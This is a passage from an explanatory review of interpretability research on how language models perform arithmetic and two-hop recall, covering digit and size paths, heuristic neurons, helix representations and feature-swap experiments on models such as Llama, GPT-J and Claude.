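| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors matched the proposed roles. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model still got the last digit right but missed by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in attention, its errors were smaller than 6.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size and attention mainly finds the remainder, but the last column shows that these roles overlap. Removing fast waves from attention lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points and removing them from the MLPs lowers it by 2, but removing them from both lowers it by 73. The MLPs must therefore contain some of the same information, which can partly make up for what attention loses. The division between attention and MLPs also may not hold in other models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for last digits come from a transcoder that imitates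 the MLPs. Both studies find a split between size and remainder, but they don't place the two computations in the same parts of the network.

The fast waves come from pre-training, the initial training on ordinary text, and are already present in the vectors that represent number tokens at the bottom of the network. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition alone, starting from random weights, the fast waves never appeared. The model reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one, as if it had a size path but no digit path. GPT-2 small reached only 54% from random weights. When the researchers gave it pre-trained number vectors and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in each of five runs.

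Most other models seem to start with similar vectors. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports equivalent waves in different model families, and number representations that were largely interchangeable between families. Strengthening the waves also reduced arithmetic errors in some cases. Among many widely used open models, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports one exception, OLMo 2 32B.

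But a model can apparently have these vectors without having a working digit path. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on arithmetic. Just before the answer, a probe could read the last digit of each number being added, but hardly ever the last digit of their sum. The probe could detect only information in a simple form at that position, so the model may have computed the digit elsewhere.

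### What wrong answers reveal

If models combine a rough size with an exact last digit, many of their wrong answers should be off by a multiple of 10. Zhou and colleagues found that this was true of 93% of GPT-J's errors, 73% of Phi-2's, 87% of PaLM-2's, and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100.

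Levy and Geva, however, explain the pattern without a size path, proposing that the model stores each digit of a number separately. If it gets a single digit other than the last wrong, the answer is off by a multiple of 10. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of Llama's wrong answers had exactly one wrong digit. Forgetting a carry in column addition also produces such errors. For 36 + 59 it gives 85, the same wrong answer that an error in a size path could give.

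Their probes support the digit account. From the activations for a number below 2,000, they recovered every digit correctly about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Llama, unlike Mistral, has a single token for each number up to 999, so its input doesn't separate those numbers into digits. A probe for the number as a whole was right less than 1% of the time. This doesn't rule out a size path, because the probe had to find the exact value and a size path needs only a rough one.

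Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama uses the separate digits. They gave it prompts like "375 + 0 =" and altered the activations to shift one digit by five, for example turning 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer for 10% to 15% of numbers, depending on the digit, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement. In about half of cases it came close, for example by changing the chosen digit but missing the target by one. The digits clearly affect the answer, but given the many misses, the model may also use other information. Levy and Geva say that it may hold several representations of a number at once.

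Some of their data fit poorly with a path that estimates size. They report that when the correct sum is 833, models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. The answer 633 has the right last two digits but is off by 200. They also asked Llama to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. If the model estimated size, it should find numbers that differ in the hundreds easiest to compare, but it got 8% of those wrong, compared with 6% when the difference was in the units.

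Error patterns alone therefore can't establish that a model uses two paths. The experiments on GPT-2-XL and Claude provide better evidence, because researchers disabled one kind of information and saw the errors they expected from losing it.

Later work suggests that exact digits and rough estimates can also combine within a single column. A model usually writes a sum from left to right, so it has to commit to the leading digits before it has written the ones that determine their carries. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that at each column the model gets the sum of that column's digits right and estimates the carry from everything further right. If $r_1$ is the digit sum of the next column to the right, $r_2$ that of the one after it, and so on, the quantity it estimates is

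$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \dots$$

The true carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. For the tens column of 36 + 59, $\Phi$ is 15/10, or 1.5, so a small error in the estimate still leaves a carry of 1. For 45 + 54, $\Phi$ is 0.9, so an estimate only slightly too high would produce a false carry and give 109 instead of 99. As this account predicts, Qwen3-4B's errors clustered where $\Phi$ was close to a whole number. The final layer also ordered its internal states by $\Phi$, with states near 0.9 closer to the next carry than states near 0.1.

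The strongest models of 2025 made errors in similar places. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several of them to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. The models often put one number's digits in the wrong columns, or carried a 1 from a column that added up to 9, or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. Together, these misalignment and carry errors accounted for 92.4% of errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% by GPT-5. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were carry errors of this kind, which occur where $\Phi$ is close to 1 and a noisy estimate would be most likely to fail. The failures also looked largely independent of one another, as random noise would be. But Bie and colleagues saw only the answers, so the resemblance to Qwen3-4B doesn't prove that the models share a mechanism. When Gemini could run code, it usually added the numbers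 with a short program and made far fewer errors.

Multiplication doesn't follow the same pattern. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small models nearly 17,000 products to compute and found that errors didn't cluster around carry thresholds. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. This could mean that a size path still works when the exact calculation fails, but it could also result from mistakes in the last few digits, which barely change the size of a large product.

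When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit matched the correct one in being even or odd 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. The model seems to track whether a digit is even or odd more reliably than it tracks the digit itself, which a strong wave with a period of 2 might produce. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B showed no such tendency, though they were also much less accurate overall. Bolton and colleagues haven't yet examined the internals of any of these models to test this explanation.

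### Whether models estimate to save work

People often estimate because an exact answer isn't worth the effort. For a 20% tip on a $61 bill, they might take 20% of $60 and leave $12. In the experiments on addition, by contrast, the rough estimate was a step towards an exact answer.

In *StreetMath*, Tseng, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models estimate when a rough answer is enough. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about shopping totals, discounts, taxes, prices by weight and tips, with prompts that encouraged estimation. Each question offered the exact answer, an approximation within 20% of it, and two answers much further off. They counted a response as exact if the written reasoning contained any trace of exact calculation.

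All five models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, gave more exact answers than good approximations. Dream-v0-Instruct-7B gave exact answers all 1,000 times. The published totals for three of the models are inconsistent. One table lists 445 good approximations for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and another lists 185, but both show more exact answers than good approximations. When the models did approximate, they typically worked out the exact value first, then rounded it, so approximating took more work than answering exactly.

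The models' activations contained at least some of the information needed to round numbers first. For numbers written in digits, probes could classify whether a number was within one of a multiple of 10 with at least 96% accuracy. For numbers written as words, the best accuracy ranged from 68% to 81%, compared with about 70% for always answering "no".

This is compatible with the evidence for a size path in Claude. *StreetMath* measures what models write, and a model could estimate the size of each sum inside a forward pass while writing only exact figures. Estimating also may not reduce a model's computation. A shopper finds a rough sum easier even when doing it in their head, but most models do about the same amount of computation for every token they write, however easy the sum, so they can reduce it only by writing less.

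Tseng and colleagues also suggest that exact and approximate arithmetic depend on largely separate parts of a model. As they removed parameters, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, collapsed almost at once, while accuracy on *StreetMath* stayed stable or even improved in most of the models. But accuracy on two tests of general knowledge and reading also stayed stable or improved. Those two tests and *StreetMath* are multiple-choice, whereas GSM8K requires the model to work out and write a number. Removing parameters may have damaged the models' ability to carry out long calculations, which would explain the difference without a separate system for approximation.

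Other models sometimes take numerical shortcuts. In *SenseMath*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4.1-mini, problems with a convenient shortcut, such as computing 98 × 14 as (100 − 2) × 14. Given a standard instruction to reason step by step, which may encourage full calculation, the models took a shortcut in fewer than 40% of their responses to problems with four-digit numbers. That share rose as the numbers got longer.

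When the researchers encouraged the models to use mathematical intuition and easy calculations, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose by up to 15% on problems with eight-digit numbers, while the models with 8 billion parameters didn't improve or got worse. The models were poor at judging when a shortcut would work and accepted nearly every problem as suitable for one. The same encouragement lowered accuracy by up to 12% on problems where estimating didn't help.

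## Whether model arithmetic is one algorithm or many heuristics

A model that splits a sum into a rough size and a last digit could find each part with an algorithm, a single procedure that gives the right answer for every input. Or it could combine many heuristics, cues that each predict the right answer on many inputs without implementing the full rule. One such cue is that two even numbers have an even sum, which rules out odd answers but leaves every even number as a candidate.

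Four studies from 2024 to 2026 disagree about how open models add in a single forward pass. One describes a bag of heuristics, another a rotation around circles, a third a separate circuit for each digit, and the fourth a reusable module that adds numbers, months and hours. All four studies examined Llama 3 models, so differences between models can't explain all of the disagreement.

### Where the work happens

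The numbers in "42 + 20 + 15 =" sit at different positions in the text, and each position could do part of the calculation. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested how much of the calculation a model needs to spread across positions in this way. In the first 15 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, they replaced the activations at each number with an average over many problems that had the same number in the same place. This stopped the positions from exchanging information about the particular problem. The average keeps what the model computes about that number and about the general form of the problem, but nothing about the other numbers.

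For the next two layers, the last position could read from all the others. After that, it could read only from itself and from the marker at the start of the text. Under these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5% of the three-number additions that it normally gets right. The model can therefore collect all three numbers at the last position and combine them there, in the second half of the network, without computing 42 + 20 at one position and adding 15 at another.

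Collecting the numbers takes very few attention heads. The two open layers together have 64 heads, and accuracy was still 95.5% after Mamidanna and colleagues removed 59 of them. Three of the remaining five each attended to a different one of the three numbers.

The restricted network kept less of the model's ability on other problems, retaining 85.4% on two-number addition and 71.0% on multiplication. It failed almost completely on short word problems and Python code, which must need additional components. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, two older open models, needed seven or eight layers to collect the numbers and still kept only 62.0% and 64.7% of their correct additions. The method works only on models that store each number as a single token, which all of these do for numbers up to some limit.

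### A bag of heuristics

Most of the computation at the last position happens in the MLPs, which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined neuron by neuron in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. By patching activations between problems, they found a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs. In Llama 3 8B, the circuit's fidelity was 0.96, which means that it gave the right answer nearly as high a logit, relative to the other candidates, as the whole model did. Within the last 16 layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep fidelity high.

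Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers, much as the Anthropic researchers did for Claude's features. Many neurons followed a recognisable pattern, such as being active when the first number was even or when the result fell within a certain range. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of those same numbers. For 226 − 68, it raises the logits of the correct answer, 158, and about 30 other numbers.

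Other neurons can narrow the choice. Suppose one promotes results that end in 8 and another promotes results between 140 and 160. The only result promoted by both of these and the neuron for 150 to 180 is 158, although none of the three has computed 226 − 68. Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, and these often supply information to later layers instead of making particular answers more likely.

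An automated procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern. The researchers then switched off all the neurons of one type and tested the model on problems that did and didn't fit the pattern. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that fit, and by less on the others. One reason it didn't fall further is that each problem fits several patterns, so other neurons still support the answer.

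In a stricter test, the researchers listed the patterns that each problem fits and removed the neurons that best matched them. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons that matched other patterns. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. The result was the same at every stage of training they examined, so the heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

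Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models combine many memorised rules, rather than using a robust algorithm or a store of memorised sums. They compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B solved with 50 that it failed. On average, the failed problems matched more neurons than the solved ones did, but those neurons contributed slightly less to the correct answer's logit.

### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a very different conclusion about some of the same models. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

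In all three, the activations for a number can be described as a position along a line combined with positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, the researchers rebuilt the activation for one number from the helix alone, using nine coordinates, and patched it into a run on a different sum. At the most effective layer, the rebuilt activation raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real one. A standard statistical summary with nine dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09.

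Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by adding their angles, as the small modular addition network does, a method known as the Clock algorithm. If $\theta_n$ is the angle of the number $n$ on one of the circles, the same cosine formula and its counterpart for the sine give the coordinates of $a+b$:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

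$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b+\cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

Take the last digits of 36 + 59. On a circle of ten numbers, each step is 36°, so 6 lies at 216° and 9 at 324°. Their coordinates are about (−0.809, −0.588) and (0.809, −0.588). The formulas give

$$\cos = (-0.809)(0.809)-(-0.588)(-0.588)\approx -1$$

$$\sin = (-0.588)(0.809)+(-0.809)(-0.588)= 0$$

The point (−1, 0) lies at 180°, five steps from the start, so the last digit is 5. The two angles add up to 540°, but the extra full turn doesn't change the position. On the circle of 100 numbers, adding 36 and 59 with the same formulas gives 95 without a separate carry.

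In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. At some layers, the nine coordinates of the sum's helix reproduced the model's behaviour better than a 27-dimensional statistical summary.

This is good evidence about the computation's inputs and outputs, but not about the step between them. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use formulas like the ones above, but they couldn't isolate that calculation in the model. Other small networks trained on modular addition use a different procedure, the Pizza algorithm, so circular inputs and outputs don't guarantee that a model uses the Clock. The helix for the sum also had less effect on the answer in Llama3.1-8B. The researchers allow that a model could combine the Clock with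 other methods.

### A circuit for each digit

Column addition treats 347 + 231 as three small sums: 7 + 1, 4 + 3 and 3 + 2. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue that models also work column by column, but handle all the columns at once. They scored each neuron by how well its activity distinguished the small sums in one column, such as 7 + 1 from 5 + 2 in the units. They took the highest-scoring neurons for each column as its candidate circuit.

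To test the circuits, they copied one circuit's activations from another problem. With the units circuit from 261 + 512 = 773, the model should answer 573 to 347 + 231 instead of 578. The table shows how often such swaps in addition problems changed only the intended digit, using the best of seven cut-off scores for membership in each circuit:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
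| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

Many swaps therefore failed, especially in the largest model. The circuits also weren't completely separate. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped the units circuit in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the intended answers rose by 31 percentage points, but the probability of answers that also took their tens digit from the other problem rose by 11 points.

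These three models can produce a three-digit answer as one token, so they need every digit in the same forward pass. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time. The researchers found that when it was about to write the hundreds digit, it had a large circuit for the hundreds, a short-lived one for the tens, and none for the units. They suggest that the tens circuit may check whether a carry will affect the hundreds. How a model splits numbers into tokens can therefore change which computation it needs.

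### A reusable addition module

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to work out which month comes six months after August. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, all in one forward pass. Language models represent the months in a circle, so one might have expected the model to count around 12 positions instead.

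The addition happens on circles like those Kantamneni and Tegmark found. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain account of the same work, gives the steps for 6 + 8. On the circle of 2, both numbers are at 0, so the sum is at 0. On the circle of 5, they are at 1 and 3, so the sum is at 4. On the circle of 10, 6 and 8 make 14, which is also at 4. These positions fit a sum of 4, 14, 24 and so on, and the model has circles of 20, 50 and 100 to distinguish between these sums.

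As in the modular addition network, the circles with shorter periods help separate close neighbours. For example, 13 and 14 are only 3.6° apart on the circle of 100 but on opposite sides of the circle of 2. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons that handle the circle of 2, probability moved from the correct month to neighbouring ones.

Researchers tested whether a model answers questions about months by first doing ordinary addition. They found the directions in its activations that hold the sum and swapped the values along them between prompts. Copying the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months produced February about as reliably as the model answers such questions normally. Copying the sum from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer 14 or, oddly, 114. Across all the month questions, this second kind of swap produced the predicted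 sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never produced a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers after the swap, which would not happen if the model had counted around a circle of 12.

Much of the model's addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Switching them off lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%, with most of the loss on sums of two large numbers. The 28 neurons fall into separate groups, one for each size of circle, and most of them also contribute to questions about months, weekdays or hours.

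Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two values that it computes from its input. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value from the starting point and the other from the number to add. The Clock formulas also require products of this kind, such as $\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b$, so these neurons could be part of the step missing from Kantamneni and Tegmark's explanation, though this is still a conjecture.

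The researchers could also change the month in the answer by setting the circles to a chosen sum, but only after making the circles ten times their normal size. Goodfire therefore calls its account "compelling, but incomplete". Feucht and colleagues haven't worked out how the model converts 14 to February, a step that seems to be a weak point for the model. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82% of month questions correctly when the interval was a year or less, and most errors came when the answer wrapped past December. Even for month questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, swapping the sum into an addition problem produced the correct total 63% of the time.

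### One neuron, two descriptions

Some of these accounts describe single neurons and others describe what groups of neurons compute, so they conflict less than their titles make it seem. The most influential neuron Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J is in layer 20. Its input is high for even sums and low for odd ones, closely following a wave that repeats every 2 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the neuron as taking its input from one circle of the helix that represents the sum, but it would also be a heuristic for even results in the terms of Nikankin and colleagues, who studied the same model.

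Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of digit circuits. They inspected the highest-scoring neurons in Llama 3 8B and found, for example, one for even results in the units circuit and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

A set of remainder neurons can be both a bag of heuristics and an algorithm. One neuron might promote even answers, and another might promote answers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Many numbers fit each pattern, but only numbers ending in 4 fit both. Two patterns for odd and even and five for remainders after division by 5 are enough to identify all ten last digits, although no single neuron identifies any of them.

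The accounts disagree about carrying. If the model places numbers on a circle of 100, the tens and units change together, so it needs no separate step for the carry. If separate circuits handle each digit, another mechanism has to add the carry. Baeumel and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B by copying the units circuit from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. The model's probability moved mainly to 572, which ignores the carry, and much less to 582, which includes it. If the rest of the network had represented only an approximate size near 578, 582 should have gained more because it is closer to 578. The result suggests that the model represents the tens digit itself, at least in three-digit sums.

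The studies also selected very different numbers of neurons:

| Study and model | Neurons selected | Basis for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 1.5% in each of 16 layers | Effect on the answer |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J | 1% of the whole model | Estimated effect on the answer |
| Baeumel and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | About 60% of an average layer | Sensitivity to the digits in one column |
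| Feucht and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% of layer 18 | Output along the directions that hold the sum |

These figures measure different things. A neuron can respond to the units digits without affecting the answer, so selecting neurons by sensitivity includes many that selecting by effect leaves out. The 28 neurons of the addition module are only part of one layer, and the experiments on them left every other layer intact.

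The accounts are also compatible on how models reuse components. The addition module is used across several subjects, but only for addition. When Nikankin and colleagues compared operations, about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation. Baeumel and colleagues found that the top 100 neurons for addition and subtraction overlapped by at most 20%.

### When heuristics amount to an algorithm

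One way to decide is to count a set of heuristics as an algorithm if its rules together cover every input in a stated range and combine to single out the correct answer each time. A real network will still make mistakes because its signals are noisy, but those mistakes should be predictable from the procedure. If the circle of 2 fails, for example, the answer should be a neighbouring number. With a looser collection of rules, some inputs fail because the network never learned an adequate rule for them.

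GPT-J's 80.5% accuracy could come from patchy rules or from a sound procedure with a lot of noise, so accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which it uses. A better test would be to write down the proposed rules, use them to predict which new sums the model will get wrong and what wrong answers it will give, and compare those predictions with its actual errors.

Some evidence supports each view. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that miss some of the cases their pattern should include, which fits a patchy set of heuristics. But Llama 3 8B had matching neurons even for the problems it failed. Support for the right answer was slightly weaker on those problems, which would also fit a noisy algorithm. Feucht and colleagues' experiments favour an algorithm for small sums in Llama-3.1-8B, because removing a particular group of neurons had the effect expected from the group's circle.

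That conclusion doesn't extend to all arithmetic. The digit circuits cover addition and subtraction, and the module covers only addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried the helix on multiplication by 1.5 and division by 5, but it did worse than the statistical summary with the same number of dimensions. Of the four accounts, only the bag of heuristics has direct evidence about how the model reaches the answer in multiplication and division.

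### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

The number in "110 cm" is larger than the one in "1.2 m", but the length is shorter. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked five base and two instruction-tuned models from the Qwen3 and Olmo-3 families to make comparisons like this. All seven became less accurate as the quantities got closer together.

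The researchers define a heuristic as a simple comparison rule that gives the wrong answer for at least one pair of quantities. "The larger number is the larger quantity" qualifies because it fails for 110 cm and 1.2 m. The correct rule uses two differences, one between the numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$ and one between the sizes of their units, $s_1$ and $s_2$:

$$M=(\log r_1-\log r_2)+(\log s_1-\log s_2)$$

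$M$ is the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers plus the difference between the logarithms of their units, and the first quantity is larger if $M$ is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the base-10 logarithms of the numbers differ by 1.96 and those of the units by −2, so $M$ is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly longer. Using either difference alone is a heuristic, while adding the exact differences is the correct rule. To tell whether a model follows the correct rule, we therefore need to know whether it keeps the exact differences or only coarse versions of them.

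Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple linear formulas to predict how strongly a model prefers one quantity over the other. The table shows the share of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences that each formula explained for metric lengths. Near ties are pairs in which one length is at most about 1.6 times the other:

| Information in the formula | All pairs | Near ties |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ alone | 69.0% | 2.2% |
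| The two exact differences | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

Errors near ties could also come from an exact comparison with some noise. But noise wouldn't make preferences there so predictable from which number and which unit is larger. A model that used only those two cues would treat 110 cm against 1.2 m exactly like 130 cm against 1.2 m, and would have to get one of them wrong. The errors are systematic, but the cues don't cover every input, so by the test of coverage they remain heuristics. (A Qwen3 model trained to reason in writing often converted the units explicitly.)

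The researchers also swapped activations between questions, taking the number difference from one and the unit difference from another. The model's answers followed these swaps more closely than swaps based on the two lengths in a common unit. This supports the idea that the model compares the numbers and the units separately. It doesn't show that the comparison is coarse, because the predicted answers came from the exact sum of the two swapped differences.

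Sasaki and colleagues offer the weighted cues as a simple, high-level description of the models' behaviour, and warn that more than one internal computation could fit it. A linear formula can also miss interactions between cues, and the swaps don't show which neurons or attention heads carry out the comparison.

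## Direct recall and step-by-step inference in two-fact questions

Recall and calculation are hard to separate in arithmetic, because even a proper calculation involves recalling small sums. The difference is clearer in questions that join two facts. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would probably think of Texas first and then of its capital, Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Texas is the bridge entity, the unstated item that connects the two facts.

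A model could also go straight from Dallas to Austin, perhaps because the two names often appear together in its training data. This is a shortcut, a path that reaches the answer without the bridge entity. Both paths give the right answer here, but a model that relies on shortcuts needs a separate association for each city, while one that finds the state and then looks up its capital can answer the question for any city whose state it knows.

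### Knowing both facts but failing to join them

Models often know both facts and still get the question that combines them wrong. Ofir Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2023. To measure it, researchers take the questions for which a model knows both facts and count how many it gets wrong.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two older open models, Llama3-8B and GPT-J, on questions that chain two to four facts. Llama3-8B could recall both facts for 1,029 of the two-fact questions but answered 420 of them (41%) wrongly. GPT-J answered 56% wrongly on the same measure. On four-fact questions for which the model could recall every fact, Llama3-8B answered 59% wrongly and GPT-J 81%.

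The gap persists in much larger models. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built questions from chains of facts in Wikidata, an open database, and put them to models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with written reasoning turned off. They tested each model only on chains whose facts it could recall individually. To limit shortcuts, they also left out any chain in which Wikidata directly links two entities that aren't neighbours in the chain. The models correctly answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops.

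The same models did far better when the prompt stated the facts. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name, so that the models couldn't answer from memory, and added 16 decoy chains. All three models answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions correctly. So these models can combine two facts stated in the prompt, but often can't combine two facts stored in their weights.

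Some models can't combine facts even when the prompt states them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, that had to answer a question about birth years from seven short sentences. The answer required one extra step, from a person to someone born in the same year. No model reliably scored above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

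### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Dallas prompt correctly, and Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for the prompt contains both kinds of path. On the two-step path, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features together activate features that raise the score of "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connect directly to these "Austin" features.

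Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "Austin" but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the features for saying a capital and left "Texas" mostly unchanged. Suppressing the features for saying a capital led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The two branches are therefore largely separate until they meet at the answer, where one supplies the state and the other the kind of answer required.

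The researchers also replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with "California" features, which changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. They found the "California" features by running the same prompt with Oakland, a city in California, instead of Dallas.

A direct association between Dallas and Austin can't explain the answer "Sacramento", because the prompt still contained "Dallas". The later layers must have used the swapped-in state, California, to find the capital. The swap therefore shows that the two-step path exists and can determine the answer.

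But the swap doesn't rule out a direct path. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the path through Texas adds 5 logits to "Austin" and the direct path adds 2. After the swap, the two-step path adds 5 logits to "Sacramento", while the direct path still adds 2 to "Austin". The model answers "Sacramento" by a margin of 3 logits, and it would give the same answer if there were no direct path. Suppressing "Dallas" doesn't show whether the direct path exists either, because it cuts both paths. To measure the direct path, researchers would have to change the "Dallas" features while holding the "Texas" features at their normal level, then see how much the logit of "Austin" falls.

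### Turning a spider into an ant

In July 2026 Anthropic published a larger set of swaps on newer models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, along with a shorter account, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a new refinement of the logit lens. For each single-token word in the vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to say the word, immediately or later in the text. The researchers average this effect over a thousand prompts, so the direction reflects a general tendency to say the word rather than its role in one sentence.

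One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At intermediate layers the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how strongly the activations pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant", swapped the two values, and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

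This experiment was repeated on 50 two-hop prompts, each time replacing the bridge entity with a random one of the same kind. The answer changed to match the new bridge entity in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The lens may capture only part of how the model represents the bridge entity, so a failed swap doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut. In a related experiment with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

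Exchanging "spider" for "ant" could also change the answer directly, with no second lookup, if the direction for "spider" overlapped with the one for "8". To check for this, the researchers swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swapping the bridge entity took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests the model uses the bridge entity before it has computed the answer.

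Only a small part of the model's representation of the bridge entity seems to matter for the second step. The researchers built a fuller representation of each bridge entity by averaging the model's activations over many prompts that imply it. They split this representation into a part the lens directions could describe, which held 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Across 90 prompts, swapping the small part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, and this fell to 6% when the researchers also held the lens directions for the bridge entity at their original values.

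In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every position over a range of layers, sparing those for words the model was about to say. Removing them over the widest range of layers cut accuracy on the 50 two-hop prompts from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Accuracy should have stayed higher if shortcuts alone could answer many of these questions. The removal also badly hurt performance on TriviaQA, where the model must produce an answer rather than choose one, so it may damage direct recall as well.

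### Screening out shortcuts

Two studies from 2024 had already looked for two-step paths in open models. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They tested whether LLaMA-2 models have any path through the bridge entity, even if another path has more influence on the answer.

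To test the first step, the researchers changed the song from "Thriller" to "Superstition" and used the logit lens to see whether the model's internal score for "Stevie Wonder" rose. It did in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. To test the second step, they artificially increased that score. In about 60% of cases, the model's predictions moved closer to those it made for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

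Both tests succeeded together about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This is weak evidence of a connected path, because two independent events with probabilities of 70% and 60% would coincide 42% of the time. The rate varied widely by question type, and for up to 23% of types, both tests succeeded on more than 80% of prompts. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

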